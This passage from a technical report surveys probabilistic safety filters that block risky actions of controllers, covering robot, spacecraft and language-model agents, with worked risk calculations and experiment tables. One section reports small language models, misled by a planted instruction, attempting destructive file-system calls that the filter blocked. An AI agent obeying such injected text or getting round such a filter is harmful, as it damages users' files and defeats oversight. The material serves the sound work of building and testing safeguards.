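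The filter needs little memory or computation to run, because it stores only one extra number and sorts the next states once for each check. It is more demanding in training, because a controller learns well only if it has the budget as an input and trains with the filter in place. With known probabilities, the 2025 version stayed within its limits throughout training on a range of small tasks and on a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The filtered controller learned more slowly than an unfiltered one, and much more slowly on a grid where the shortest route led through lava.

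### Budgets on learned models

When the model is wrong, a budget filter is more dangerous than a cautious list because it lets the controller use the whole allowance. Suppose the estimate for a's immediate harm is 0.2 but the true value is 0.3. The filter then leaves a budget of 0.375 at y, the controller plays c with probability 0.94, and the true risk is 0.56.

The 2026 experiments described at the start of the report, in which filters built on a single estimated model often missed the required safety level, showed the same effect. As the number of samples grew, the rewards of the interval-based filters rose towards those of a filter that used the true probabilities.

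The limits varied widely. Pacman had to avoid the ghost with probability 95%, or 50% in a version with slippery moves. On one grid, a robot that touched a bomb had to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for another step, with probability 99%. The Pacman filter tracked only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, which gives 4,624 states. It ignored the coins, which can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways. This abstraction makes the method practical on games of this size.

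The 45 test episodes are too few to confirm the stricter limits. A filter with three times the violation rate that the 99% rule allows would still complete all 45 without a violation about a quarter of the time. The evidence for safety is the proof and the confidence level of the intervals.

### Filters that only watch the controller

Heck and colleagues' filters receive the controller's proposed action probabilities and keep a record of the run. They do not need budgets from the controller. They all assume that the model's probabilities are known exactly.

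The optimistic filter adds up the risk that the controller has taken beyond the minimum. Each step adds the probability of the path so far times the amount by which the proposed action raises the lowest achievable risk. The filter accepts the action if the new sum is at most p − β(s₀), and otherwise permits only the safest actions. In x, action a adds 0.3, which is within the limit of 0.5. In y, the path has probability 0.7, so c would add 0.28. The filter blocks c because the sum would reach 0.58.

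This filter never interferes with a safe policy, but it can allow unsafe ones. In the model with two rooms, the harmful action adds 0.5 in whichever room the run visits, so the filter accepts it in both. The filter guarantees only that the choices seen in any one run are consistent with some safe policy.

The pessimistic filter is based on the opposite assumption, that the controller will do the worst thing possible everywhere else. It adds up how much safer each proposal is than the worst one, again weighted by the probability of the path, and permits risky actions only once the sum reaches the worst-case risk at the start minus p. In the example, this threshold is 0.58 − 0.5 = 0.08. Playing a with certainty contributes nothing, so the filter blocks it. Playing a with probability t contributes 0.58(1 − t), which is enough if t is at most 0.86. Every policy that the filter permits is safe,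 but the filter also blocks many safe policies.

In the experiments, the optimistic filter had no advantage over a simpler rule that has no guarantees and permits any action whose lowest achievable risk is within a fixed margin of the state's lowest achievable risk. The pessimistic filter was as restrictive as a filter that permits only the safest actions.

### Extending a filter from experience

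The filters from the previous section that grow by adding recorded choices are more useful. Heck and colleagues tested three versions. The first processes a log in advance and stores a separate decision for each history. The second does the same while the controller is in use, updating between runs. The third processes a log but ignores the history, so it produces an ordinary allowed-action set. The table shows the share of the controller's choices that each filter allowed when the limit was 20%.

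| Task and controller | Risk without a filter | Safest actions only | Log, no history | Log, with history | Updated between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone model, reward-seeking | 24% | 21% | 24% | 66% | 54% |
| Large drone model, reward-seeking | 91% | 16% | 16% | 74% | 73% |
| Power management, reward-seeking | 48% | 77% | 92% | 91% | 87% |
| Small drone model, random | 96% | 72% | 81% | 72% | 72% |

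When a drone pursues its reward, a filter that remembers history can allow it many more actions than a plain list can. A plain list can include an action only if it is acceptable after every history the list permits, and few risky actions are. On the large model, the filter with history allowed 74% of the choices and reduced the risk from 91% to the permitted limit of 20%.

Memory doesn't help with a random controller, because the controller rarely repeats a history and a stored decision applies only to the history that produced it. The plain list did better with the random controller and in power management, since each decision covers every visit to a state. A sensible plan is to extend a plain list first, and to add history only if the controller is fairly predictable and the list still blocks too many actions.

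Most of the filters built from logs came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 logged steps. The filters with history used up to about 430 MB of memory and processed between 700 and 2,300 queries per second, versus 2,200 to 2,900 for the filter that permits only the safest actions. Most of the extra computation is a small linear program, solved at each query to check whether the proposal is a mixture of choices that the filter has already accepted.

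The extension method is easy to adapt when uncertainty sets replace known probabilities. Its safety check computes a worst case over the accepted choices, and that maximisation can include the adversary's choices, as it does in ordinary value iteration. The running sums are harder to adapt because they use the probability of the path so far, which is not fixed in an interval MDP.

### Narrowing the intervals

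If the diagnostic test blames the intervals, the cheapest improvement is a better formula. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build their intervals from a fixed data set with Hoeffding's inequality. For n samples and a failure probability τ, the interval extends

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2n}}$$

on each side of the estimate. The width does not depend on how rare the outcome is. In the earlier example of 1,000 samples without a fall, this interval is as loose as the L1 ball, so switching to Clopper-Pearson intervals can bring many actions back below a 10% threshold. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and point out that tighter intervals are possible.

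More data narrow the intervals further, but each new calculation adds a chance of error. An engineer who recomputes 95% intervals ten times may have up to a 40% chance of getting at least one set wrong. To limit this risk, the engineer can fix the sample sizes in advance, for example at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 per state and action, and give the j-th calculation a failure probability of δ/2ʲ. The intervals are then all correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The engineer can also intersect each new interval with the old one, so the uncertainty sets never grow.

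Rerunning the procedure on the narrower sets can still produce a worse policy. Suppose that on the icy floor, 5,000 samples of each action put the chance of a fall at 7.3–8.8% for the stride and 1.6–2.4% for the shortcut. The stride now passes the 10% test, so the procedure keeps it. But taking the shortcut and then the stride has a worst-case risk of 0.024 + 0.976 × 0.088, or 11%, so the procedure removes the shortcut. The robot can now take only the detour from the start, and it never reaches the edge where the stride is available. With the original 50 samples, it could have taken the shortcut and crept.

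The old allowed-action set remains safe after the update because the new uncertainty sets lie inside the old ones. The better method keeps that set and tests the removed actions one at a time, as in the repair. On the icy floor, this keeps the shortcut and excludes the stride.

### Getting data about blocked actions

A cautious filter can block the collection of data that would narrow its intervals. Brorholt and colleagues found that a filter rebuilt from the controller's own experience can get stuck in this way. Their method rebuilds the filter every 1,000 episodes by default, and the controller ignores the filter at 5% of its steps and picks any action at random. Without these random actions, the controller stopped finding better routes in two of the five test environments. But with them, a run of 100 steps has less than a 1% chance of staying within the filter throughout, so the filter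 guarantees nothing during learning.

In their test task, which rewards visits to checkpoints near a gravity well, an unfiltered controller earned an average reward of 30.4 and crashed in 99% of episodes. The adaptive filter reduced crashes to about 4%, with a reward of about 8. A filter built with the true probabilities crashed about as often but earned 19.9, so imperfect knowledge reduced the reward by more than half. More frequent updates lowered the reward, probably because an early update locks the filter into the few routes that the first data cover. The reward was −2.3 with an update every 250 episodes and 12.9 with one every 2,000, although the less frequent updates led to crashes in 8% of episodes.

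Brorholt and colleagues also tried optimistic filters, which sometimes led to safer final policies than cautious ones. In an aircraft task, the cautious filter kept the controller on the first tolerable route and blocked less explored routes that may have been safer.

Shortening the filter's lookahead also allows more actions, but it is a poor method because it can lead to violations. In one task, the controller chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road that carries some risk at each of its 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the controller took the risky road and 40% of episodes ended in a violation. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, no episodes did.

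A risk budget allows exploration without giving up the guarantee. On the icy floor with the original intervals, the shortcut uses 0.03 of the 0.1 budget, which leaves 0.07/0.97, or 0.072, at the edge. The worst-case risk is 0.04 for creeping and 0.19 for striding. The filter can therefore let the robot stride on up to 21% of its visits to the edge, chosen at random. The violation probability then stays at or below 10% even if striding is as dangerous as its interval allows. At that rate, 5,000 crossings by the shortcut would give the robot about 1,000 new samples of striding, an action that the procedure had removed.

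## Results on a simulated spacecraft and on AI agents that call tools

Reed and Lahijanian tested their procedure in simulations of a two-coordinate system and a satellite, both with a threshold of p = 0.05. Both tests used the algorithm as published, so the resulting filters may lack some actions that the repairs described earlier would restore. Baheri and Wei later built a related filter for software agents that run on language models.

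### A system with two coordinates

The system moves inside a square four units wide. The controller switches between several modes of motion, and noise shifts each coordinate by at most 0.01 per step. Reed and Lahijanian recorded 1,000 moves for each mode, learned the dynamics from them and built interval MDPs for three settings. None of the safety rules had a time limit.

| Setting | Time to build the model | Time to remove actions |
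|---|---|---|
| Empty square | 966.6 s | 0.3 s |
| Square with obstacles | 966.5 s | 0.3 s |
| Wet area, drying area and charger | 970.7 s | 0.8 s |

Almost all of the building time went into computing where each region can lead under each mode, which doesn't depend on the safety rule. If a designer changes the rule and the old regions still fit, the computer only has to rebuild the product with the automaton, which took one to four seconds, and remove actions again.

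They then simulated a million random starts in each setting, with 1,000 steps per start, and no filtered run broke its rule. With 95% confidence, the violation rate is below about three in a million for those starts and controllers. A threshold of 5% would have permitted 50,000 violations. The gap is unsurprising, because a positive threshold over an unlimited horizon only permits risk on the way to states where harm is impossible, and such a large square with noise of 0.01 probably contains many of those states.

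The published formulas appear to conflict with the all-time guarantee. As explained earlier, they add 1 − ρ to the upper bounds to allow for a failed regression bound. The upper bound on the probability of leaving the square is therefore at least 1 − ρ from every region and under every mode. The adversary can use this probability at every step, so over an unlimited horizon V is 1 everywhere and there is no safe set.

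Yet the procedure did find safe sets here. The implementation may have used ρ = 1, and the looser regression bound, which always holds, would justify that choice. Or value iteration may have stopped too early. Once the other changes become negligible, each sweep adds only about 1 − ρ to the values, and if that is less than the tolerance ε, the run ends while the values are still small. Reed and Lahijanian report neither ρ nor ε for these runs, so the simulations are better evidence of safety than the certificate.

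### A satellite with 35 modes

The satellite can point at the sun to charge its battery, send data to the ground, slow its reaction wheels (the spinning discs that turn it), or use one of 32 imaging modes. Six numbers describe its state: the battery charge, the wheel speed, the rates of rotation about three axes, and the pointing error relative to the sun. It becomes unsafe if the charge falls below 20% or the normalised wheel speed exceeds 1.2.

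Reed and Lahijanian used Basilisk, a flight-approved spacecraft simulator, to record 125,000 one-minute moves per mode, about 4.4 million in total. They divided the state space into 51,450 regions. Building the model took 17 hours and removing actions took 273 seconds on a machine with 128 GB of memory.

The filter could guarantee safety for two steps (two minutes) from 59.6% of the regions. From another 20.4%, no mode could guarantee it. The remaining 20% are presumably the unsafe regions.

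They then simulated 1,000 satellites on random low orbits, with a controller that chose modes at random. Without the filter, every satellite failed well before the ten-orbit limit, usually because it ran out of power. With the filter, every satellite stayed safe for all ten orbits. The random controller is a weak baseline, since it chooses among 35 modes and so points the satellite at the sun for only about one minute in 35.

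| | Proved, if the assumptions hold | Observed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Two coordinates | Less than a 5% chance of ever breaking the rule, from each certified region | No violation in a million runs of 1,000 steps per setting |
| Satellite | Less than a 5% chance of becoming unsafe within two minutes, from 59.6% of regions | No failure in 1,000 runs of ten orbits, under random choices |

The proof covers every controller that obeys the filter, but only for two minutes. Ten low orbits take about 15 hours, or 450 such periods, and a 5% risk in each would make failure almost certain. The simulated satellites did far better, with a failure rate over ten orbits below 0.3% at 95% confidence. That result applies only to a controller that chooses modes at random, and one that kept choosing the most dangerous allowed mode might fail much more often.

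The proof also assumes that the next state depends only on the six numbers, the mode and bounded noise. None of the six numbers indicates whether the satellite is in the Earth's shadow, where pointing at the sun doesn't charge the battery. The wheel speed is a single number that doesn't include which way the wheels are turning. The noise term has to cover all such differences, and the simulations can't establish that it does.

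When Reed and Lahijanian asked for safety for all time, the procedure found no safe action in any state. They blame their choice of state variables, particularly the omission of the wheels' direction, and suggest adding more variables. The share 1 − ρ would also be enough to cause this result, though it must have been small, because with six dimensions and two steps the risk is below 5% only if the failure probability τ of each regression bound is below about 0.4%.

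### How the size of the regions affects cost and caution

Large regions can also make the filter too cautious. As an invented example, suppose each region covers ten percentage points of battery charge and taking images drains at most one point per minute. A battery at 20.5% could fall below the 20% limit within a minute, so the model must include this possibility for the whole region from 20% to 30%. The filter then forbids imaging even at 29%, where the spacecraft could safely take images for several minutes. With one-point regions, it would forbid imaging only below 21%.

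If the satellite may be in shadow, every mode can drain the battery. The charge can then fall from 30.5% to 29.5%, into the next region down. The model records only the region, so in the next minute the adversary can act as if the charge were 20.5% and push it below the limit. The modeled battery can therefore lose ten points in two minutes, although a real one would take ten minutes. As a result, a two-minute rule certifies only charges of 40% or more. Over an unlimited time, the adversary can push the battery below the limit from any charge, so no state is safe.

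One-point regions would fix the two-minute result and certify almost every charge above 22%. They wouldn't fix the all-time result, because the model doesn't represent the shadow ending. Fixing that result would require another variable, such as the satellite's position in its orbit.

Using smaller regions in six dimensions takes much more computation and storage. A grid of 51,450 regions has only about six slices per dimension. Halving every width would multiply the number of regions by 2⁶ = 64, to about 3.3 million. The computation, which took 16 hours and consisted mainly of working out where regions lead, would take about six weeks. Each region could also lead to up to 64 times as many others, so the number of stored transitions could grow by a factor of about 4,000.

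Other methods reduce the caution with less computation. Nazeri and colleagues split each region into small cells only while computing the intervals, which tightens them without adding states. The model still discards the exact position after each step.

Gracia and Lahijanian keep the same regions but change the uncertainty set. In their model, each piece of the noise leads with a fixed probability to a small group of regions, and the adversary chooses only within that group. In their example with six regions, the noise has five equally likely pieces, and piece i leads to region i or i + 1. Suppose region 1 is unsafe and so has a value of 1, regions 2 and 3 have a value of 0.5, and the others have 0. With intervals, the adversary can give probability 0.2 to region 1 and 0.4 each to regions 2 and 3, for a risk of 0.6. In the new model, the adversary picks the worse region for each piece, for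 a risk of (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.4. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that their model is never more cautious than the interval version for the same regions. Its worst case can be computed without a linear program, but the model uses more memory.

### Flying a trained controller behind the filter

Testing with a random controller reveals little about whether a satellite can still do its job behind the filter. *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian, 2024) had earlier tested this on a simpler model with four modes and 100 states. Reed and colleagues ran the simulator 10,000 times for each state and mode and treated the observed frequencies as exact probabilities, so their guarantees hold only for that model. A filter that tolerated no risk blocked every action, so they used three filters with a threshold of 5%.

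The controller had to take five images in alternating modes within three orbits. Training on the task alone produced a controller that completed it in 92.7% of runs but broke the safety rule in 55.3% and lost the spacecraft in 10.9%. With any of the three filters, this controller completed the task in 79–82% of runs, broke the rule in fewer than 1%, and never lost the spacecraft.

The way the satellite's controller was trained had a large effect on how well it worked with the filters. A controller that was penalized in training for breaking the safety rule, and given a filter only afterwards, completed the task in 85–86% of runs. The filters corrected it about four times per successful run, compared with 14 times without the penalty. Controllers trained with the filter already in place completed the task in only 62–75% of runs. They learned to rely on the corrections, and the filter rejected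 about half of their choices.

The three filters differed in their guarantees but performed almost identically. Reed and colleagues took this as a sign that their model of the spacecraft was too cautious, and again suspected that the cause was including the wheel speed without its direction.

### Language-model agents and an action that always stops

Baheri and Wei use the short list of yes-or-no facts described earlier instead of a language-model agent's whole transcript, which has no fixed size. In their simulated file system, the facts are whether the agent is in the protected directory, has permission to write, has confirmation for the change and has already issued a destructive call. These four facts have 16 combinations, so with six possible actions there are only 96 state-action pairs to consider.

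One of the six actions is HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person. Every filter must allow HALT in every state, so the agent always has a safe option and the problem with fallback actions described earlier doesn't arise. A certified filter also always exists, because a filter that allows only HALT has no risk. Both results assume that stopping is harmless, which is reasonable for a program that edits files but not for a satellite, which keeps losing charge when it stops acting.

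The filter stays valid when an operator replaces the language model, because it relies only on how the environment responds to each call. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, also describe agents with yes-or-no facts, but they use the logs to learn how the agent behaves, so their model can become outdated whenever the agent changes. Their monitor intervenes when the estimated chance of staying safe drops below a limit. In household tasks, adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks, while a strict version that halts the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lost more of the completed tasks. In a simulated driving test, they learned each model from only 30 runs, which they describe as well below what a formal guarantee requires.

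### Removing one action at a time

Reed and Lahijanian remove every action that fails the threshold in its own state. Baheri and Wei instead limit the risk from the starting state over a fixed number of steps, and they remove one action at a time until the total is low enough. They measure an action's usefulness by how often a reference controller, which tries to complete the task, uses it. The algorithm works as follows:

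1. Allow every action and compute the worst-case risk V from the start, using the L1 uncertainty sets described earlier. If it is within the limit, stop.
2. Find the worst controller that the current filter allows. In each state it may visit, take the action it chooses there, except HALT, as a candidate for removal.
3. For each candidate, recompute the risk from the start as if that action were gone.
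4. If some removals would bring the risk within the limit, put these first, starting with the one that leaves the risk closest to the limit. Rank the others by the reduction in risk divided by the cost, which is the action's usefulness plus a small constant.
5. Remove the highest-ranked action that leaves a route to the goal. If there is none, remove the highest-ranked action anyway. Then start again with the smaller set.

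Suppose the risk is 0.40 and the small constant is 0.01. Removing one action would lower the risk to 0.30, but the reference controller uses that action half the time, so its score is 0.10/0.51, or about 0.2. Removing a different action instead would lower the risk only to 0.35, but the reference controller never uses that action, so its score is 0.05/0.01 = 5 and the algorithm removes it first.

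Without the usefulness term, the easiest way to protect the start is to block the few actions that lead away from it. The algorithm would then produce a filter that is safe but doesn't let the agent do anything.

The algorithm always ends with a certified filter, because it either meets the limit or eventually leaves only HALT. Baheri and Wei don't claim that this filter is the best possible. An action removed early may be safe to restore after later removals, so the repair that adds actions back one at a time would be useful here too. The certificate covers only runs that begin in the chosen starting state. The risk from other states may exceed the limit if the agent is unlikely to reach them.

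### A grid where the true risk is known

Baheri and Wei first used a 7 × 7 grid, where they could compute the risk exactly. The central 3 × 3 block is unsafe, and the start and the goal are in opposite corners. Each move slips with probability 0.16, and a run lasts 16 steps. With no filter, the worst controller reaches the unsafe block almost every time.

They built a filter from 12,000 logged episodes with a limit of 0.10. It mostly forbids moves towards the block and leaves a route around it. The certified risk was 0.072, and the true worst-case risk was 0.009. They then ran three controllers behind the filter for 40,000 episodes each. The worst controller the filter allows reached the block in 1.0% of episodes, consistent with the true worst-case risk. A competent controller and a random one never reached it.

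Much of the gap between 0.072 and 0.009 comes from the limited data. For the same filter, the certified risk was 0.189 with 3,000 episodes and 0.023 with 120,000, while the true risk stayed the same.

When the algorithm builds a new filter from more data, however, the true risk can rise. The test with 100 independent data sets at each of two sizes, in which the certificate held every time, shows this:

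| Logged episodes | Average certified risk | Average true worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.076 | 0.002 |
| 12,000 | 0.074 | 0.008 |

With more data, the uncertainty sets shrink, so the algorithm meets the risk limit after removing fewer actions. The extra data therefore gave the agent more choice but left the certified risk about the same. More data makes the system safer only if the operator also lowers the limit.

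### Five filters built from the same logs

In the simulated file system, the agent must obtain confirmation before making an authorised change to a protected file. It causes harm if it changes protected files through permissions it took before confirmation, or if it sends a message after a destructive call elsewhere. Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did either, and built five filters from these logs with a risk limit of 0.05. The results are averages over 200 repetitions.

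| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with the worst controller | Share of pairs it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids any pair seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian, 95% | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Point estimate | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Robust, with L1 sets | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

The point-estimate filter treats observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Because the logged agent was careful, the logs contain no harmful outcomes, and the estimated model gives them probability zero. Value iteration then computes zero risk for every state that isn't already unsafe, so the filter forbids nothing and certifies zero risk. A controller that deliberately takes one of the harmful routes causes harm every time.

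More logs from the same agent wouldn't have helped. Every pair that met the required 4,000 samples already had at least 9,118 observations, but the agent had never made the dangerous calls. The robust filter assumes the worst listed outcome for any call without enough data. It forbade only four of the 96 pairs, which was enough to block both routes to harm.

The certificate was correct for the logged agent but gave no protection once another controller took over. Counting how often each pair occurred was safe in this case, but it forbade 77 of the 96 pairs and gave no bound on the risk.

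A competent agent completed the task 99% of the time with each of the five filters and never proposed a forbidden call, so a test with a well-behaved agent could not have revealed which two filters were dangerous.

### Language models behind one filter

Baheri and Wei next used the robust filter, without rebuilding it, to check calls from language models. They tested three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two randomness settings. With the scripted agent, this made seven controllers, which each ran 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150 episodes, the agent read a planted instruction meant to mislead it into causing harm. When the filter blocked a call, the program asked the model for another one, up to the limit on refusals described earlier.

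The table shows five of the seven controllers:

| Controller | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, filter | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion, not random | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion, not random | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion, not random | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 billion, random | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

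None of the 1,050 filtered episodes ended unsafe. With 95% confidence, the average unsafe rate is below 0.29% and the rate for each controller is below 2%. The simulated environment was designed to satisfy the proof's assumptions, so the result shows that the filter works with real language models but not that a real file system would behave the same way. The models are small by late-2026 standards, and a more capable agent may be better at finding effects that the engineer's list omits.

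The largest of the three models caused harm only when it was misled, and the filter blocked the harmful calls without changing its success rate. The middle model tended to change permissions before it had confirmation. When the filter blocked this, the model often went back to get confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. The smallest model always began with the forbidden call. In the setting without randomness, it never completed the task, though it always stopped safely.

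Blocking a call can also make matters worse, because the agent's next steps depend on whether the call went through. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) ran the same 389 tasks with and without filters that used a language model to judge each call. The stricter filter prevented 34 successful attacks, but five others succeeded only with the filter on. A more lenient filter prevented 29, and 22 others succeeded only with it on. Some of these differences may be chance variation between runs. Even so, Ray proves that two systems can have identical logs without a filter and respond differently to a block. A certificate that covers every allowed controller already includes such reactions in its risk, but measuring the effect on the agent's usefulness requires a test with the filter running.

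### Testing whether the facts are enough

The certificates depend on the Markov assumption. For each state-action pair, Baheri and Wei test it by grouping the recorded outcomes by the preceding state. If the assumption holds, the groups differ only by chance. A statistical test flags pairs whose groups differ too much, with a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs at 5%.

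They also measure the largest L1 distance between groups and compare it with the distances they get after shuffling the group labels. The test flagged no pairs with the full list of facts, but flagged four of seven after they deleted the fact that records confirmation. The largest distance was then 0.18, while shuffling the labels gave a distance above 0.16 only 5% of the time.

Grouping the samples by the previous action as well raised this distance to 0.63 but left fewer samples in each group, so the test flagged only two of the seven pairs. Using more history can therefore reveal a stronger effect but make it harder to confirm.

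A test like this would have been useful for the spacecraft. Reed and colleagues say that their three quantities aren't Markov on their own, since the next rotation rate also depends on how far the spacecraft is from its target orientation. They started each simulation from a random orientation to average out this effect. Averaging gives the right probability for a random orientation, but a controller may keep steering the spacecraft into orientations that are worse than average.

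### Checks before relying on a result

Each of these checks would expose a problem that appeared in the studies above:

1. Compare the certified time with the length of the task. The satellite had a guarantee for two minutes and flew for 15 hours. If the guarantee has to cover N periods in a row, the total risk can reach N times the limit, and the system must also start each period in a certified state.
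2. For a rule without a time limit, look for states where harm is impossible under the allowed actions, even for the adversary. If there are none, the true worst-case value is 1 everywhere, and any smaller value comes from stopping too early. The published formulas for the two-coordinate system have this problem unless ρ = 1.
3. List the state-action pairs that have little or no data and see what the model assumes about them. The point-estimate filter assumed that harm it had never seen was impossible. An untried action should count as capable of the worst outcome on the list.
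4. Ask someone who knows the environment to go through the list of possible outcomes for each action, including the actions that no logged agent has tried. In the file system, this list was the only source of information about the harmful calls.
5. Run the Markov test on logs that won't go into the certificate. Deleting a single fact made the test fail in the file system, and the satellite's wheel speed lacked a direction. If the test leads to new facts, build the certificate from fresh logs. Passing the test doesn't prove that the facts are enough.
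6. Run the worst allowed controller against the filter, in a simulator or a sandbox. Value iteration already supplies this controller. A competent agent did equally well behind safe and unsafe filters, and the satellite met only a random one.
7. Check that the action of last resort is really safe in every state where the filter may need it. HALT was harmless for the file-system agent, but a fifth of the satellite's regions had no mode that could guarantee two safe minutes.
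8. If the filter allows too little, divide one part of the state space more finely and repeat the calculation there. If more actions survive, the regions were too large. If nothing changes, the state probably lacks a variable, as Reed and Lahijanian suspected when their all-time rule left no safe action.
9. Run the actual agent behind the filter and measure how often it completes its task. Repeat this for every new agent, even though the safety certificate carries over. The same filter raised one language model's success rate more than tenfold and left another unable to finish a single task.
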